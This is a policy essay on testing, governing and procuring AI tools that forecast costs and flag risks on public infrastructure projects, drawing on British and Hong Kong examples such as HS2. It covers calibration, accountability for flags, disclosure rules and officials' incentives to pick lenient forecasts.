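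Crowdfunding campaigns also end quickly, whereas a railway approved in 2027 may not have a final cost until 2040. By then the department will have replaced the model many times. Officials can get earlier evidence by registering forecasts of tender prices, construction start dates and spending after two years as well. An AI that gets these badly wrong probably shouldn't influence the budget. Accurate early forecasts are weaker evidence that it is reliable, because large overruns can appear late.

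Even after a long wait, there may be few results. With 25 finished projects, an estimate of P80 coverage has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 25), or 8 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated AI would cover 20 of the 25 on average, but anything from 16 to 24 would be unsurprising, so an AI whose "P80" was really a P70 could easily pass. Cutting the standard error to 4 points takes 100 projects, if their results are unrelated. Testers would learn much less from projects that were all built during the same surge in steel prices.

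Testers can get a larger sample by combining roads, railways and bridges, as long as each project has its own P80. But even if 80% of all the projects come in at or below their P80s, the share could be 90% for roads and 60% for railways, so testers should also publish the separate figures, however rough they are.

Warnings can also change the results they predict. Suppose the AI forecasts a 40% overrun on a tunnel because nobody has drilled boreholes. The team drills them, reroutes the tunnel, and finishes with a 10% overrun. The forecast was 30 points too high, but the warning may be why the project went well. If the team had ignored it and overrun by 40%, the forecast would have been exactly right.

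During a trial, the department could keep a random half of the forecasts sealed until the projects finish. It could then measure the AI's accuracy on the sealed half and compare the two halves to see whether the warnings reduce overruns. Withholding warnings would be reasonable because an untested AI's warnings aren't yet known to be worth following, and every project would still get its normal reviews. The main drawback is again the small number of projects. With 20 in each half, and overruns that vary as much as those in Park's British data, the difference in average overrun between the halves would have a standard error of about 13 points.

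### The cost of too much pessimism

An AI can avoid optimism by adding money to every cost estimate, but that can tie up money unnecessarily. If it adds an unneeded 10 percentage points to the uplifts for ten railways, each estimated at £4 billion, it ties up £4 billion, the estimated cost of another railway. Hong Kong's regular underspending shows that money can be tied up this way without AI.

Excessive caution can also stop good projects. Suppose the £4 billion railway would bring benefits worth £5.5 billion. It is worth building at the weighted forecast of £5.24 billion but not at the class forecast of £5.6 billion. If the weighted forecast is right, refusing the line loses £260 million in net benefits. This loss never appears in the overrun statistics, because nobody builds the line or learns what it would have cost. A department that judged its AI only by whether overruns fell would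 therefore favour forecasts that are too pessimistic.

Letting the AI raise an uplift but never lower it would add pessimism. For example, the AI might suggest an uplift 20 percentage points above the reference class's half the time and 20 points below it the other half. With a weight of 0.3, these suggestions would raise or lower the uplift by 6 points and cancel out on average. Ignoring the reductions would add an average of 3 points, or £120 million on a £4 billion line.

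It is better to penalise the AI equally for overestimates and underestimates, and to put the caution into the choice of percentile. If being a pound short does four times as much harm as leaving a pound idle, the right budget is the P80, which has an 80% chance of being enough. An extra pound on top of that budget has a 20% chance of being needed and an 80% chance of sitting idle. Because a shortfall is four times as harmful, the expected gain and loss are equal. If the two harms were the same, the right budget would be the P50. Ministers can argue openly about how much a shortfall matters, which they can't do if someone has already built the caution into the forecast.

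## Who answers for the result when an AI flags a risk or misses one?

After a railway project overruns, a parliamentary committee can question the officials who ran it, but not the AI tool that assessed it. What those officials have to explain depends on whether the tool flagged the problem and what they did next.

### Who is answerable in Britain

Most of the responsibility falls on the senior responsible owner. Under Government Project Delivery's *Appointing senior responsible owners in government* (2026), the owner of a project in the Government Major Projects Portfolio is personally accountable to Parliament for delivery decisions. The owner also answers to ministers and to the accounting officer, the senior official responsible to Parliament for the department's spending.

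The *Unity programme SRO appointment letter* makes the senior responsible owner accountable only for implementation within agreed terms and leaves ministers to account for policy decisions. The imaginary railway's owner would therefore explain how the team managed the tunnel, and ministers would explain why the town got a railway instead of buses.

NISTA shares the outcomes of gate reviews of portfolio projects with the accounting officer, the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, but the department remains accountable for delivery.

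*The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025), the official guidance on checking government analysis, also requires accounting officers to ensure that their departments have suitable processes for checking models, including AI. The analyst who produced a model can't be the person who formally checks it.

Outsiders may now find it harder to learn who owned a project when a flag appeared. Departments must publish the appointment letters of owners in the main portfolio, but the government removed more than 100 projects from it in April 2026. Owners of projects that still need Treasury approval remain personally accountable to Parliament, but the new rules don't require departments to publish those owners' letters.

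### A correct flag that the owner acts on

Suppose the Early Warning System flags the railway in its second year of construction. The owner investigates, finds water entering the tunnel and spends £20 million on drainage. The line opens on time. The owner answers for the decision and the £20 million. If she had needed to drop a station to pay for the drainage, ministers would have answered for that, because they approved a line with three stations.

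She needs a good record even though the project went well, because success makes the flag look like a false alarm and the drainage like wasted money. An engineer's dated report on the water would show that the risk was real and the drainage was needed. The Government Analysis Function recommends keeping a decisions log for analysis, which records each decision, its date, the reason for it and who signed it off. The owner's response to the flag could go in the same log.

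Officials also need to keep the documents the tool used. The Public Sector Fraud Authority's *Fraud Risk Assessment Accelerator*, an AI tool that drafts assessments for experts to finish, deletes its generated files from cloud storage after each run. This may be good for security, but if a project tool did the same, the department would need to keep the output, the model version and copies of the source documents elsewhere to be able to reconstruct a warning later.

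### A correct flag that nobody acts on

An owner who saw the flag and did nothing is responsible for that choice. The Ministry of Justice's *Natalie Ceeney SRO letter* made Ceeney responsible for pausing or terminating her programmes where necessary, and for escalating problems she couldn't resolve. An owner with a letter like this can't argue that stopping the work was somebody else's job.

But an owner can only ignore a flag she received. NISTA is building the Early Warning System into its review processes and doesn't say who receives each flag. If a NISTA analyst saw the railway's flag and dismissed it as weak, the decision to ignore it was the analyst's, and the owner's files would have no record of it.

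Owners also change jobs. Suppose one dismisses a flag in 2028 and leaves in 2029, and the overrun emerges in 2032. Without a log of who dismissed the flag, the committee would question a successor who may never have heard of it.

Later reviews catch some ignored warnings. NISTA expects Gate 3 reviewers to evaluate what the team did about recommendations from earlier assessments. If Assure Assist flagged at Gate 2 that the railway had no borehole results, and the reviewers recommended drilling, the Gate 3 team would check whether anyone had drilled. If the reviewers left the point out of their recommendations, the check wouldn't cover it. Requiring a short written response to every AI finding would prevent such omissions, but only if the tool produced few enough findings for people to answer them properly.

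People ignored warnings long before AI. Klakegg, Williams and colleagues (2011), in *Identifying and acting on early warning signs in complex projects*, studied nine systems for overseeing projects in Australia, Norway and the United Kingdom. They interviewed 14 experts and examined eight projects to see whether assessments had found the right warning signs and whether anyone had acted on them. They concluded that project professionals are not very good at detecting early warnings and are even worse at acting on them, although the people in charge of the oversight systems had reported that those systems were successful. Eight projects are too few to show how often warnings are missed or ignored.

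Some of the reasons have little to do with information. Klakegg and colleagues cite earlier research on "creeping" crises, in which people understand the warning signs but don't deal with them until the crisis arrives. They also describe workplaces that discourage people from voicing fears, and periods of construction so busy that managers miss the signs. One of their interviewees said of past projects, "There are many lessons identified, but not very many learned." Interviewees said people had no time, were reluctant to "air dirty laundry", or thought each project unique. Reports short enough for people to read also left out context that readers needed.

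An AI flag can help with detection, but it doesn't address most of these obstacles. A bare red flag has the same weakness as those short reports, because the owner can't tell from it what to do. She can act more easily on "payments for tunnelling have stopped since March" than on a 70% risk score.

The researchers also found that formal assessments were best at finding problems in a project's documents and procedures. As projects became more complex, people depended more on experience and "gut feel" to notice trouble. An owner may therefore have good reasons to overrule a tool that reads only documents or quarterly data, and she should write them down when she does.

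### A false flag that stops the work

Suppose the flag is wrong. The owner halts tunnelling for three months at a cost of £5 million a month, and her engineers find nothing. She answers for the £15 million because the tool and the reviewers only advised her. If ministers had cancelled the line because of the flag, they would answer for the cancellation, and nobody would learn that the flag was wrong.

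She may have decided well even though the pause cost £15 million and the flag was wrong. In the earlier example of a tool monitoring 150 projects, 36% of the flags were right. If halting the work would save £60 million whenever a flag is right, the expected saving is about £22 million, which is more than the pause cost. On those figures, pausing was a sensible gamble, even though the flag was probably wrong. But if a £1 million inspection could have settled the question without stopping the work, pausing was a poor decision whether or not the flag was right.

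To judge her fairly, the committee would need the tool's record of hits and false alarms up to the day she stopped the work, not just a general statement that the tool was "highly accurate". The committee would also need to know what cheaper checks were available.

### A risk that the tool misses

The owner still answers for a project that the tool failed to flag. In the same example, two of the 128 projects without a flag turned red, a rate of 1.6%, compared with 6.7% for all 150. She could reasonably take some comfort from the lack of a flag, but not enough to cancel the boreholes.

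Someone also has to answer for the tool, and who that is depends on why it missed the risk. If the railway's team reported good progress while the tunnel was flooding, the department has to explain the data, since accounting officers approve what their departments supply for NISTA's annual report. If the data showed the problem but the model missed it, whoever built and checked the model should explain why.

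Investigators could tell these causes apart by rerunning the saved version of the tool on the saved data. If it now flags the railway, somebody probably ran it incorrectly the first time or failed to pass on the warning. If it still misses the problem, investigators can check whether the data contained any sign of the water.

A tool that catches 80% of troubled projects will miss the other 20% even when it works as designed, so a miss may not be a fault. The department using the tool should have known this rate before relying on it. For real errors, the Government Analysis Function cites the Department for Education as an example of openness. After a mistake in its school funding calculations for 2024–25, the Department for Education reviewed its own checks and published an independent review.

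### How Hong Kong passes warnings upward

Hong Kong's rules make it harder for a flag to go unreported. According to APM, amber projects go to heads of department, who take action to recover them, and red projects go to the permanent secretary's regular meetings. The project team therefore doesn't decide whether its superiors hear about the problem. If officials keep minutes of those meetings, the minutes would show who knew about a red flag and what they decided, which a British committee might struggle to establish.

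Discussing each red-rated project takes up a lot of senior officials' time. If 20 projects are red and each gets 15 minutes, the meeting lasts five hours. The permanent secretary also can't plausibly claim ignorance of a project that was on the agenda.

The Hong Kong Development Bureau lists among its duties both helping to vet the technical feasibility of proposed projects and later monitoring their progress and spending. Its leaders may therefore receive warnings about projects the bureau cleared. Sending those warnings to outside auditors as well would make it harder for the bureau to overlook its own mistakes.

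### Did the reviewer decide, or the tool?

Holding a reviewer responsible for a rating assumes that the reviewer chose it. But a reviewer who sincerely says "I would have rated it amber anyway" may be wrong, as the estate agents in the anchoring experiment were.

NISTA could test how flags affect reviewers' judgement by asking reviewers to record a rating before and after they see each flag. Suppose reviewers change their rating in 10 of 40 reviews, and later events support eight of the ten changes. The flags would seem to be improving their judgement. If events supported only two of the changes, reviewers would be giving the tool too much weight. If reviewers never changed a rating, the flags would have no effect on ratings, however accurate they were.

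Blame could also make reviewers defer to the tool. A reviewer who overrules a correct flag has to defend that decision alone, but can point to the tool after following a false one. Following the flag is then safer for the reviewer's career, even when the reviewer has information that the tool lacks. A committee can reduce this pressure by asking whether the reasons were good when the reviewer wrote them down, not just who turned out to be right.

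### What a vendor can be held to

A department remains responsible for a forecast it buys. The Government Analysis Function says that departments are accountable for meeting the Function's standards even when an outside organisation does the analysis. The department might sue a vendor for a bad forecast, but it would have to show more than that the forecast was wrong, since even a well-calibrated P80 should prove too low for one project in five.

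The best-known dispute of this kind involved a human forecaster. Brisbane's Clem7 toll tunnel opened in 2010 and attracted far less traffic than the engineering firm AECOM had forecast. The tunnel's owner went into receivership within a year, and its receivers and investors sued AECOM. AECOM settled, so no court decided whether the forecast had been negligent or misleading. The case shows that a bad forecast can cost a forecaster money, but not how much care the law requires or how a court would treat an AI model. The claimants were also private parties who had lost money on the tunnel, and taxpayers would rarely have such a claim if a railway they funded overran.

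A department can get more certainty from its contract by requiring the vendor to use the model version the department tested, disclose the model's false alarms and misses, and keep every forecast. The department can check compliance within a year or two, long before it knows the final cost of a railway.

A contract that penalised only missed risks would encourage the vendor to flag almost everything. In 2023, 89% of major projects had an amber or red rating for on-time delivery, according to NISTA's *Supporting assurance reviews for government's infrastructure projects*. A vendor could have satisfied such a contract by predicting "amber or worse" for every project.

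### Which disclosure rules apply?

British government departments must publish records of some of the algorithms they use. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) covers tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions that affect the public. Scoring and triage can count as significant influence, and flagging a project seems very similar. But the duty is meant for decisions about particular people, organisations or groups, and the policy's examples of tools that are probably exempt include ones that predict road and rail use.

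Project flags therefore probably fall outside the duty. A contractor might argue that a flag had an economic effect on an organisation if it led the department to stop the contractor's work, but this would stretch the policy's purpose. Departments can still publish a record voluntarily, and the Public Sector Fraud Authority has a published record for its drafting tool, which only officials use. In June 2026, the government's *Algorithmic transparency records* listed organisations including the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, but not NISTA, so any record of NISTA's tools would have to appear under another body's name.

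Foreign rules have a similar gap. The European Union's AI Act places heavy duties on listed high-risk uses, including AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying water and electricity. Forecasting the cost of building a road isn't on the list. Canada's directive applies even if an official makes the final decision, but the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes decisions about clients, meaning individuals or businesses. A warning about the government's own railway would not normally be a decision about a client.

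A 2013 Treasury review encouraged British government departments to list their business-critical models, and the Ministry of Defence published such a list for 2025. A model can qualify if it significantly influences funding or if an error could cause serious economic damage, so a tool that changes railway budgets should be listed.

But these lists and records only describe tools, so they wouldn't show that a tool had flagged the railway in March 2028. The National Audit Office could find out, because it has a legal right to see departments' documents, and a select committee could ask the owner. A member of the public could file a freedom of information request, but the department might refuse, arguing that disclosure would discourage frank advice.

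Hong Kong's quarterly reporting on selected projects has the same gap. The Development Bureau's *PWP 2024 Q3 Report* (2025) doesn't list flags among its key information, and it came out in the February after the quarter ended. Completed projects drop out of later reports, so anyone comparing old warnings with results would have to save each edition.

### Would officials be less candid?

Publishing the AI's risk flags would make correct ones harder to ignore and let outsiders count the false alarms. The main objection is that officials would protect themselves by reporting less.

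Publishing flags is a serious risk for Britain's Early Warning System because the system relies on data from the departments it monitors. Suppose two railways each discover a £200 million problem in September. One owner reports it immediately, the tool flags her project, and newspapers write about it. The other waits until spring and gets no flag. Publication would punish the honest owner and encourage others to report late, leaving the tool with worse data.

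A team in Hong Kong could avoid a payment-based flag by paying the contractor late or early, but the contractor would notice. Hong Kong could therefore publish its flags sooner than Britain, with less damage to its data.

NISTA could test the objection that publication makes owners less candid by comparing their quarterly ratings, since only the fourth-quarter ones appear in its annual report. If the objection is right, the ratings owners give their own projects should improve in the fourth quarter and worsen in the next. New budgets at the start of the financial year could cause a similar pattern, so NISTA should compare these projects with those exempt from publication. Few projects are exempt, but several years of data would give a larger sample.

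Until someone runs that test, Britain could publish the total number of flags, hits, misses and false alarms each year and give auditors the individual flags immediately. It could publish those flags two years later, with the owner's response to each. The delay would give owners less reason to hide bad news, and it would keep a contractor from learning during price negotiations that the government expects an overrun.

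## What do officials gain or lose by buying an accurate tool?

An owner can weaken a warning system by reporting bad news late, but the officials who buy a forecasting tool can do more damage earlier, without lying, by choosing a lenient one. Suppose three vendors forecast the imaginary railway's cost at £1.3 billion, £1.5 billion and £1.7 billion, and all three seem competent. An official who needs the line approved has a reason to find the method behind the lowest forecast the most convincing. The evidence that officials would give in to this temptation comes from how they have handled ordinary estimates, not from purchases of AI.

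### Who benefits from a low forecast?

Suppose the railway will bring benefits worth £1.4 billion and cost £1.54 billion. An accurate tool would show 91p of benefit for each pound, and ministers should refuse the line. A lenient forecast of £1.1 billion shows £1.27 per pound, so they approve it. The true cost emerges after the government has spent £900 million. Finishing the line will cost another £640 million, and each of those pounds will bring £2.19 of benefit.

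Ignoring the £900 million already spent on the railway is correct, because cancelling the project wouldn't bring it back. But ignoring past spending also means that a promoter's cost forecast only has to look low until construction is well under way.

An accurate forecast in 2020 might well have stopped HS2, the high-speed railway that Britain is building between London and Birmingham. The National Audit Office's *High Speed Two reset* (2026) gives the Department for Transport's own calculations. If officials had known the current costs in 2020, they would have estimated the benefits at 0.3 to 0.4 times the costs, which counts as poor value. The ratio for finishing the line now is 1.5 to 6.4, because the calculation leaves out past spending and includes the cost of cancelling.

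A finance ministry has more reason to want accuracy, since it has to find the extra £440 million when a rail line budgeted at £1.1 billion costs £1.54 billion. It also compares bids from many departments, and a lenient forecast for one project leaves less money for the others. But it may prefer a tool that is too pessimistic, because it is unlikely to be blamed for rejecting a good railway.

Assurance bodies gain credibility from a correct warning, but they also need project teams to talk to them. The UK government's *Review of implications for the Civil Service and wider public sector* (2026), which Stephen Lovegrove wrote after HS2's troubles, found that it was unclear whether NISTA's predecessor was advising HS2's managers or judging them. The managers assumed it was judging them and became less open. A tool that regularly embarrassed project teams could also make them less open, even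 if it was accurate.

Vendors depend on whoever signs the contract. If the promoter signs it, a high forecast may end the project and the vendor's work on it, while nobody will know for ten years whether a low forecast was wrong. Vendors may not know how accurate their own tools are. Pinsent Masons' *AI set to drive construction in Hong Kong SAR*, a law firm's account of a discussion among industry executives, says that most AI firms in the sector are start-ups that lack enough data and rely on construction companies for it. Those companies often have no commercial reason to share data or run extensive tests. A design contract may allow only about six months for testing, whereas training a model properly can take years.

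### How HS2 got its budget

HS2 is a useful case because officials used the outside view to set its 2020 budget. Stewart's *Major Transport Projects Governance and Assurance Review* (2025) reports that the Department for Transport relied mainly on reference class forecasting to decide how much to add to a £35 billion estimate. Transport secretary Alexander's *HS2 6-monthly report to Parliament* (2026) now puts the cost at £70.9 billion to £82.2 billion, also in 2019 prices.

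| 2020 figure | Amount | Latest estimate is higher by |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | £35 billion | 103% to 135% |
| Target cost (P50) | £40 billion | 77% to 106% |
| Total funding (P75) | £45 billion | 58% to 83% |

The range is £87.7 billion to £102.7 billion in more recent prices, and the Public Accounts Committee's *Delivering HS2 and Euston* (2026) still used the upper figure in September. The National Audit Office calls the estimate highly uncertain and expects a firmer one in spring 2027.

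The 2020 uplifts were small, at 14% for the P50 and 29% for the P75. The British rail uplifts from 2004 were 40% for the P50 and 57% for the P80, which would have given £49 billion and £55 billion. The difference may have an innocent explanation, such as an allowance for risk already included in the £35 billion. Even the 2004 P90 would have given only about £59 billion, £12 billion below the low end of the latest range. The National Audit Office attributes the increase to changes in scope and inefficient delivery as well as underestimation, so a better forecast in 2020 could have anticipated only part of it.

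Stewart understood that the Treasury's guidance for HS2 was to use P50 for the target and P75 for the total. He considers both too optimistic and suggests P70 and P95. He also describes a desire to present an "affordable cost" at each approval. In the main construction contracts, the baseline costs came down to what seemed affordable, while the government's allowance for the risks it kept went up. An accurate AI forecast of the contract price alone would have missed the increase in that allowance.

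In January 2020, officials reassured ministers that the contingency would cover the cost increases seen on 70% to 75% of comparable projects, though they also warned that costs might rise further. Lovegrove concludes that nobody could reliably make that comparison with the information available then. A precise percentile from an AI tool could give ministers the same false security.

The incentives changed after approval, because a delivery company benefits from a budget it can meet. By November 2023, HS2 Ltd, the government company building the line, was forecasting a cost of £49 billion to £57 billion, while the department preferred a range of £45 billion to £54 billion. When HS2 Ltd produced an interim range of £54 billion to £66 billion in June 2024, the department called it unreliable. The estimates covered slightly different plans, but the latest range is above all of them, and HS2 Ltd's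 forecasts were closer to it than the department's.

Stewart thinks the department and the Treasury distrusted the company's figures and doubted that it would spend a bigger budget carefully. So a finance ministry may reject even an accurate forecast if it fears that managers will treat a high number as permission to spend.

A low target can be a sensible answer to that fear. HS2 Ltd's current target is £93.2 billion, which Alexander says is deliberately in the lower half of the range to encourage efficiency. This does no harm as long as ministers budget from the range and everyone knows that £93.2 billion is a target. But Stewart found that the 2020 targets were so low that they soon became unrealistic, people began to ignore the performance measures, and the pressure to control costs disappeared. Project managers can therefore benefit from an accurate tool, even if it makes approval harder.

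Northern Powerhouse Rail, the next large railway, already has a £45 billion budget. Young (2026), in *Northern Powerhouse Rail risks becoming 'another HS2', MPs warn*, reports that MPs called this budget "decoupled from reality" because the project still had no detailed design after 12 years. Officials who bought a forecasting tool for it today would know in advance that a forecast within the budget was the convenient answer.

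### The lowest of three forecasts

Officials who choose the most convenient forecast introduce bias even if every tool is unbiased. Suppose a railway will cost £1 billion and several tools forecast the cost independently. Each tool's errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of £200 million, so about two-thirds of its forecasts fall within £200 million of the true cost. If officials always adopt the lowest forecast, their budget will be too low on average.

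With two tools, the lower forecast is below the average of the two by half the gap between them. The gap has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, or 1.41σ, and the average size of a normally distributed gap is about 0.80 times its standard deviation. Half the gap is therefore 0.5 × 0.80 × 1.41σ, or 0.56σ. Since the two forecasts are right on average, the lower one is 0.56σ too low. More tools make the shortfall larger:

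| Forecasts obtained | Average shortfall of the lowest | Average lowest forecast | Overrun on that budget | Chance that the lowest is too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | £1,000 million | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56σ | £888 million | 13% | 75% |
| 3 | 0.85σ | £830 million | 20% | 88% |
| 5 | 1.16σ | £768 million | 30% | 97% |

The project-selection effect also arises when officials choose among forecasts for one railway instead of among railways. An overrun of 20% or 30% would look like ordinary optimism bias, and an investigator who tested the chosen tool on other projects would find nothing wrong with it.

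Officials can do this with one language model instead of five vendors by varying the prompts, sets of documents or reference classes. Runs of the same model share many of their errors, which reduces the shortfall, by half if the correlation between the errors is 0.75. But extra runs cost very little, and the lowest of 20 such runs would still be 0.93σ too low on average, a larger shortfall than from the lowest of three independent tools.

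How long the damage lasts depends on why the chosen forecast was low. If it was low by chance, the tool's forecast for the next railway will be right on average. But if the tool tends to forecast too low, its forecasts for later projects will have the same bias. Officials can reduce this danger by comparing tools on finished projects, where the outcomes are known, rather than on the railway awaiting approval.

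If officials had averaged the same three forecasts, the result would have had no bias and a standard deviation of σ/√3, or about £115 million instead of £200 million. Officials who hide two of the forecasts therefore lose useful information and also set the budget too low.

### Choosing the P50 in plain sight

Officials can lower a budget by almost the same amount without hiding anything, by budgeting at the P50 instead of the P80. If a railway's possible costs are normally distributed, the P80 is 0.84σ above the P50. On the £1 billion line, that difference is £168 million, compared with about £170 million for taking the lowest of three forecasts. Officials who did both would budget £830 million on average for a line whose P80 is £1,168 million.

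A minister who sees "P50" can ask why the department accepts an even chance of overrunning, but can't ask about two forecasts that nobody mentioned. A P50 can still suit a department that spreads its risk over many projects, but HS2 was too big for its risk to be spread this way. According to Stewart, it was due to take 29% of the Department for Transport's capital spending in 2022–23. The department covered that year's excess with money that other programmes hadn't spent, but couldn't keep doing this.

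### What do governments ask for?

Hong Kong now requires AI on many of its public works. The Development Bureau's *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technology* (2026), a circular issued in March, applies to consultancies over HK$15 million and works contracts over HK$30 million that go out to tender from 1 June. Government clients must check each firm's AI proposal against a list of requirements before accepting it, and senior officials can grant exemptions.

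That list, the Development Bureau's *Inventory of Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technology in Capital Works Projects* (2026), covers designing foundations and retaining walls, checking tender documents, and finding information in site records to write reports. None of these uses involves forecasting a project's cost or finish date.

The inventory doesn't require evidence of accuracy. Designers must report the time they saved and how much closer the design comes to the maximum load it can safely carry, which indicates less wasted material. For the other two uses, firms only have to summarise how the AI helped. The tools must link their findings to the source so that a person can check them, but this only helps people check what the tool found. Nobody has to count what it overlooked, so a firm could meet the requirements with a tool that fails to flag a third of the clauses missing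 from a tender.

According to the circular, earlier trials saved time and made documents easier to handle, so the government is asking for more of those benefits. That approach is reasonable for clerical work but would be a poor way to buy forecasts, because officials may be unable to tell a fast tool from an accurate one when they buy it.

In Britain, Government Project Delivery obtained money from the Government Efficiencies Accelerator Fund to develop and expand Assure Assist. Savings from a tool that halves preparation time can be measured within months, while evidence that it prevents overruns would take years to gather. Officials also published a figure for the tool's agreement with reviewers, which suggests they didn't ignore accuracy. But the wider data and AI programme has now closed, and the next goal is everyday adoption, so someone else will have to check whether the tool's questions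 covered the problems that later arose.

Britain has also given departments more projects to oversee directly (Wood, 2026, *A positive first year for NISTA*). On 1 April 2026, the Government Major Projects Portfolio shrank to about 80 projects, from 189 the day before according to NISTA's annual report, or "over 200" according to its chief executive (Wood, 2026, *A more targeted approach*). To qualify, a project must now support a top government priority, have whole-life costs of more than £1 billion and be among those that would benefit most from central scrutiny.

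For more than 100 projects, the cut gives the department that wants the project more say over who checks it and, presumably, with which tool. There is a good argument for the cut, though. Wood says that a larger portfolio risked spreading NISTA's experts too thinly and making reviews generic, and the Treasury will still examine spending that needs its approval. NISTA expects these departments to keep sending it data and offers them AI analysis in return. It could use that data to run one standard forecast for every project, whichever tool the department prefers.

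### Who should buy the tool?

The simplest remedy is for someone other than the promoter to buy the tool, but it is hard to find a buyer with no stake in the result. The Treasury's guidance favoured a P50 for HS2's target, and NISTA supports projects as well as reviewing them. The National Audit Office is more independent, but if its tool influenced an approval, it would later have to audit a decision it had helped to make.

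Independent advice is also of little use if nobody has to act on it. The Department for Transport had a team of outside experts, equivalent to about six full-time staff, monitoring HS2. Stewart found a backlog of the team's recommendations that nobody had followed up, partly because neither the department nor HS2 Ltd took full responsibility for them. An independent buyer would need the power to demand a written answer from the promoter when the promoter's budget is lower than the buyer's forecast.

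Private investors might be better buyers, since they can lose their own money. Stewart and Lovegrove credit them with imposing discipline on the Thames Tideway sewer. But their incentive depends on how much of any extra cost they bear. The Public Accounts Committee's *Sizewell C* (2026) examines a nuclear power station that may cost up to £47.7 billion. At that price, consumers' bills could rise by a total of £9.8 billion before the station is finished and by another £12 billion while it operates, but private investors would put in only an extra £30 million. That gives them no strong reason to pay for a better forecast.

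### Fixing the tool in advance

A department could still buy its own tool if it had to commit to one before seeing any forecast for the project. It would name the model version, prompt, documents, reference class and percentile in advance, and accept the resulting forecast. This would stop officials from picking the lowest of several forecasts, though they could still choose a tool known to be lenient or edit the documents.

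A strict rule against rerunning the forecast would also be hard to keep. Railways change during planning, so officials have good reasons to run it again, and a better model will probably appear before a slow project reaches approval. It would be more practical to allow new runs but log every run automatically and show them all to whoever approves the money. When officials change tools, they could run the old and new ones on the same documents, so that nobody mistakes a £200 million fall caused by the new tool for progress on the design.

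Lovegrove's review for the UK government recommends regular red-teaming, in which people outside the drafting team look for gaps in the advice to ministers. With a complete log of the tool's runs, these reviewers could ask why the advice used run 4 and not run 7.

### Scoring forecasts later

Publishing forecasts and scoring them later would show which tools are worth buying again, but the wait can be long. HS2 may not be fully open until 2043, so a forecast made at its approval in 2020 could go 23 years without a final score. The officials who chose the tool will have left long before then, so the prospect of a bad score would hardly deter them from buying an inaccurate one.

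Officials can see that a cost forecast was much too low before a project finishes, but they have to wait until the end to see that one was too high. By March 2026, HS2 Ltd had spent close to its original budget and was likely to need about as much again, so it was already clear, long before 2043, that £45 billion wasn't enough. Early scores would therefore make pessimistic tools look better than they are, and buyers should allow for this.

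Scoring forecasts also requires governments to publish them. The Cabinet Office's *Cabinet Secretary 2016 HS2* (2026) contains two reports on the railway, published with redactions ten years after they were written. The Public Accounts Committee wants publicly accessible data on Sizewell C and says reporting only once a year would be totally inadequate.

A public record could also protect accurate forecasters whose forecasts are unwelcome. In January 2020, Lord Berkeley, the vice-chair of a panel reviewing HS2, published a dissenting report with higher costs than the official ones. Lovegrove says that Berkeley's estimates proved much closer, although the highest of several forecasts will always look good after a large overrun. Lovegrove also says that there was good reason to doubt the method behind the estimates and that the panel had dismissed them after considerable questioning. Without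 a record of past forecasts, ministers couldn't easily have told whether Berkeley was perceptive or just pessimistic.

### Paying for accuracy and punishing deception

Governments could make part of a vendor's fee depend on the accuracy of its forecasts. For a P80, the contract could penalise underestimates four times as heavily as overestimates of the same size, so that the vendor would lose least, on average, by reporting its true estimate. A flat penalty for any overrun would instead encourage the vendor to forecast far too high a cost to avoid being penalised.

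The delay also weakens a bonus for accurate cost forecasts. A £1 million bonus due in 15 years is worth about £240,000 today to a company that discounts future money at 10% a year, and a start-up may not survive to collect it. A promoter that likes low forecasts can offer the vendor another contract next month. Part of the fee could depend on earlier results, such as tender prices and spending after two years, but the vendor would then have less reason to get the final cost right.

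Penalties for officials and delivery companies face a similar problem. Lovegrove found that the sanctions available against HS2 Ltd were either inadequate or inadequately applied, and argues that the government should have given more consideration to replacing the company's senior managers. He also notes a proposal for a fundamental reset of any project that exceeds its agreed funding. That would make an overrun harder to ignore, but managers who feared a reset might delay admitting that their project needed one.

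A wrong forecast is also poor evidence of dishonesty. It is fairer to punish conduct that auditors can check, such as deleting an unfavourable run of the tool, removing a borehole report from the documents, or telling ministers about one forecast when there were three. Auditors could find this misconduct within months of approval, while the people responsible were still in their jobs.
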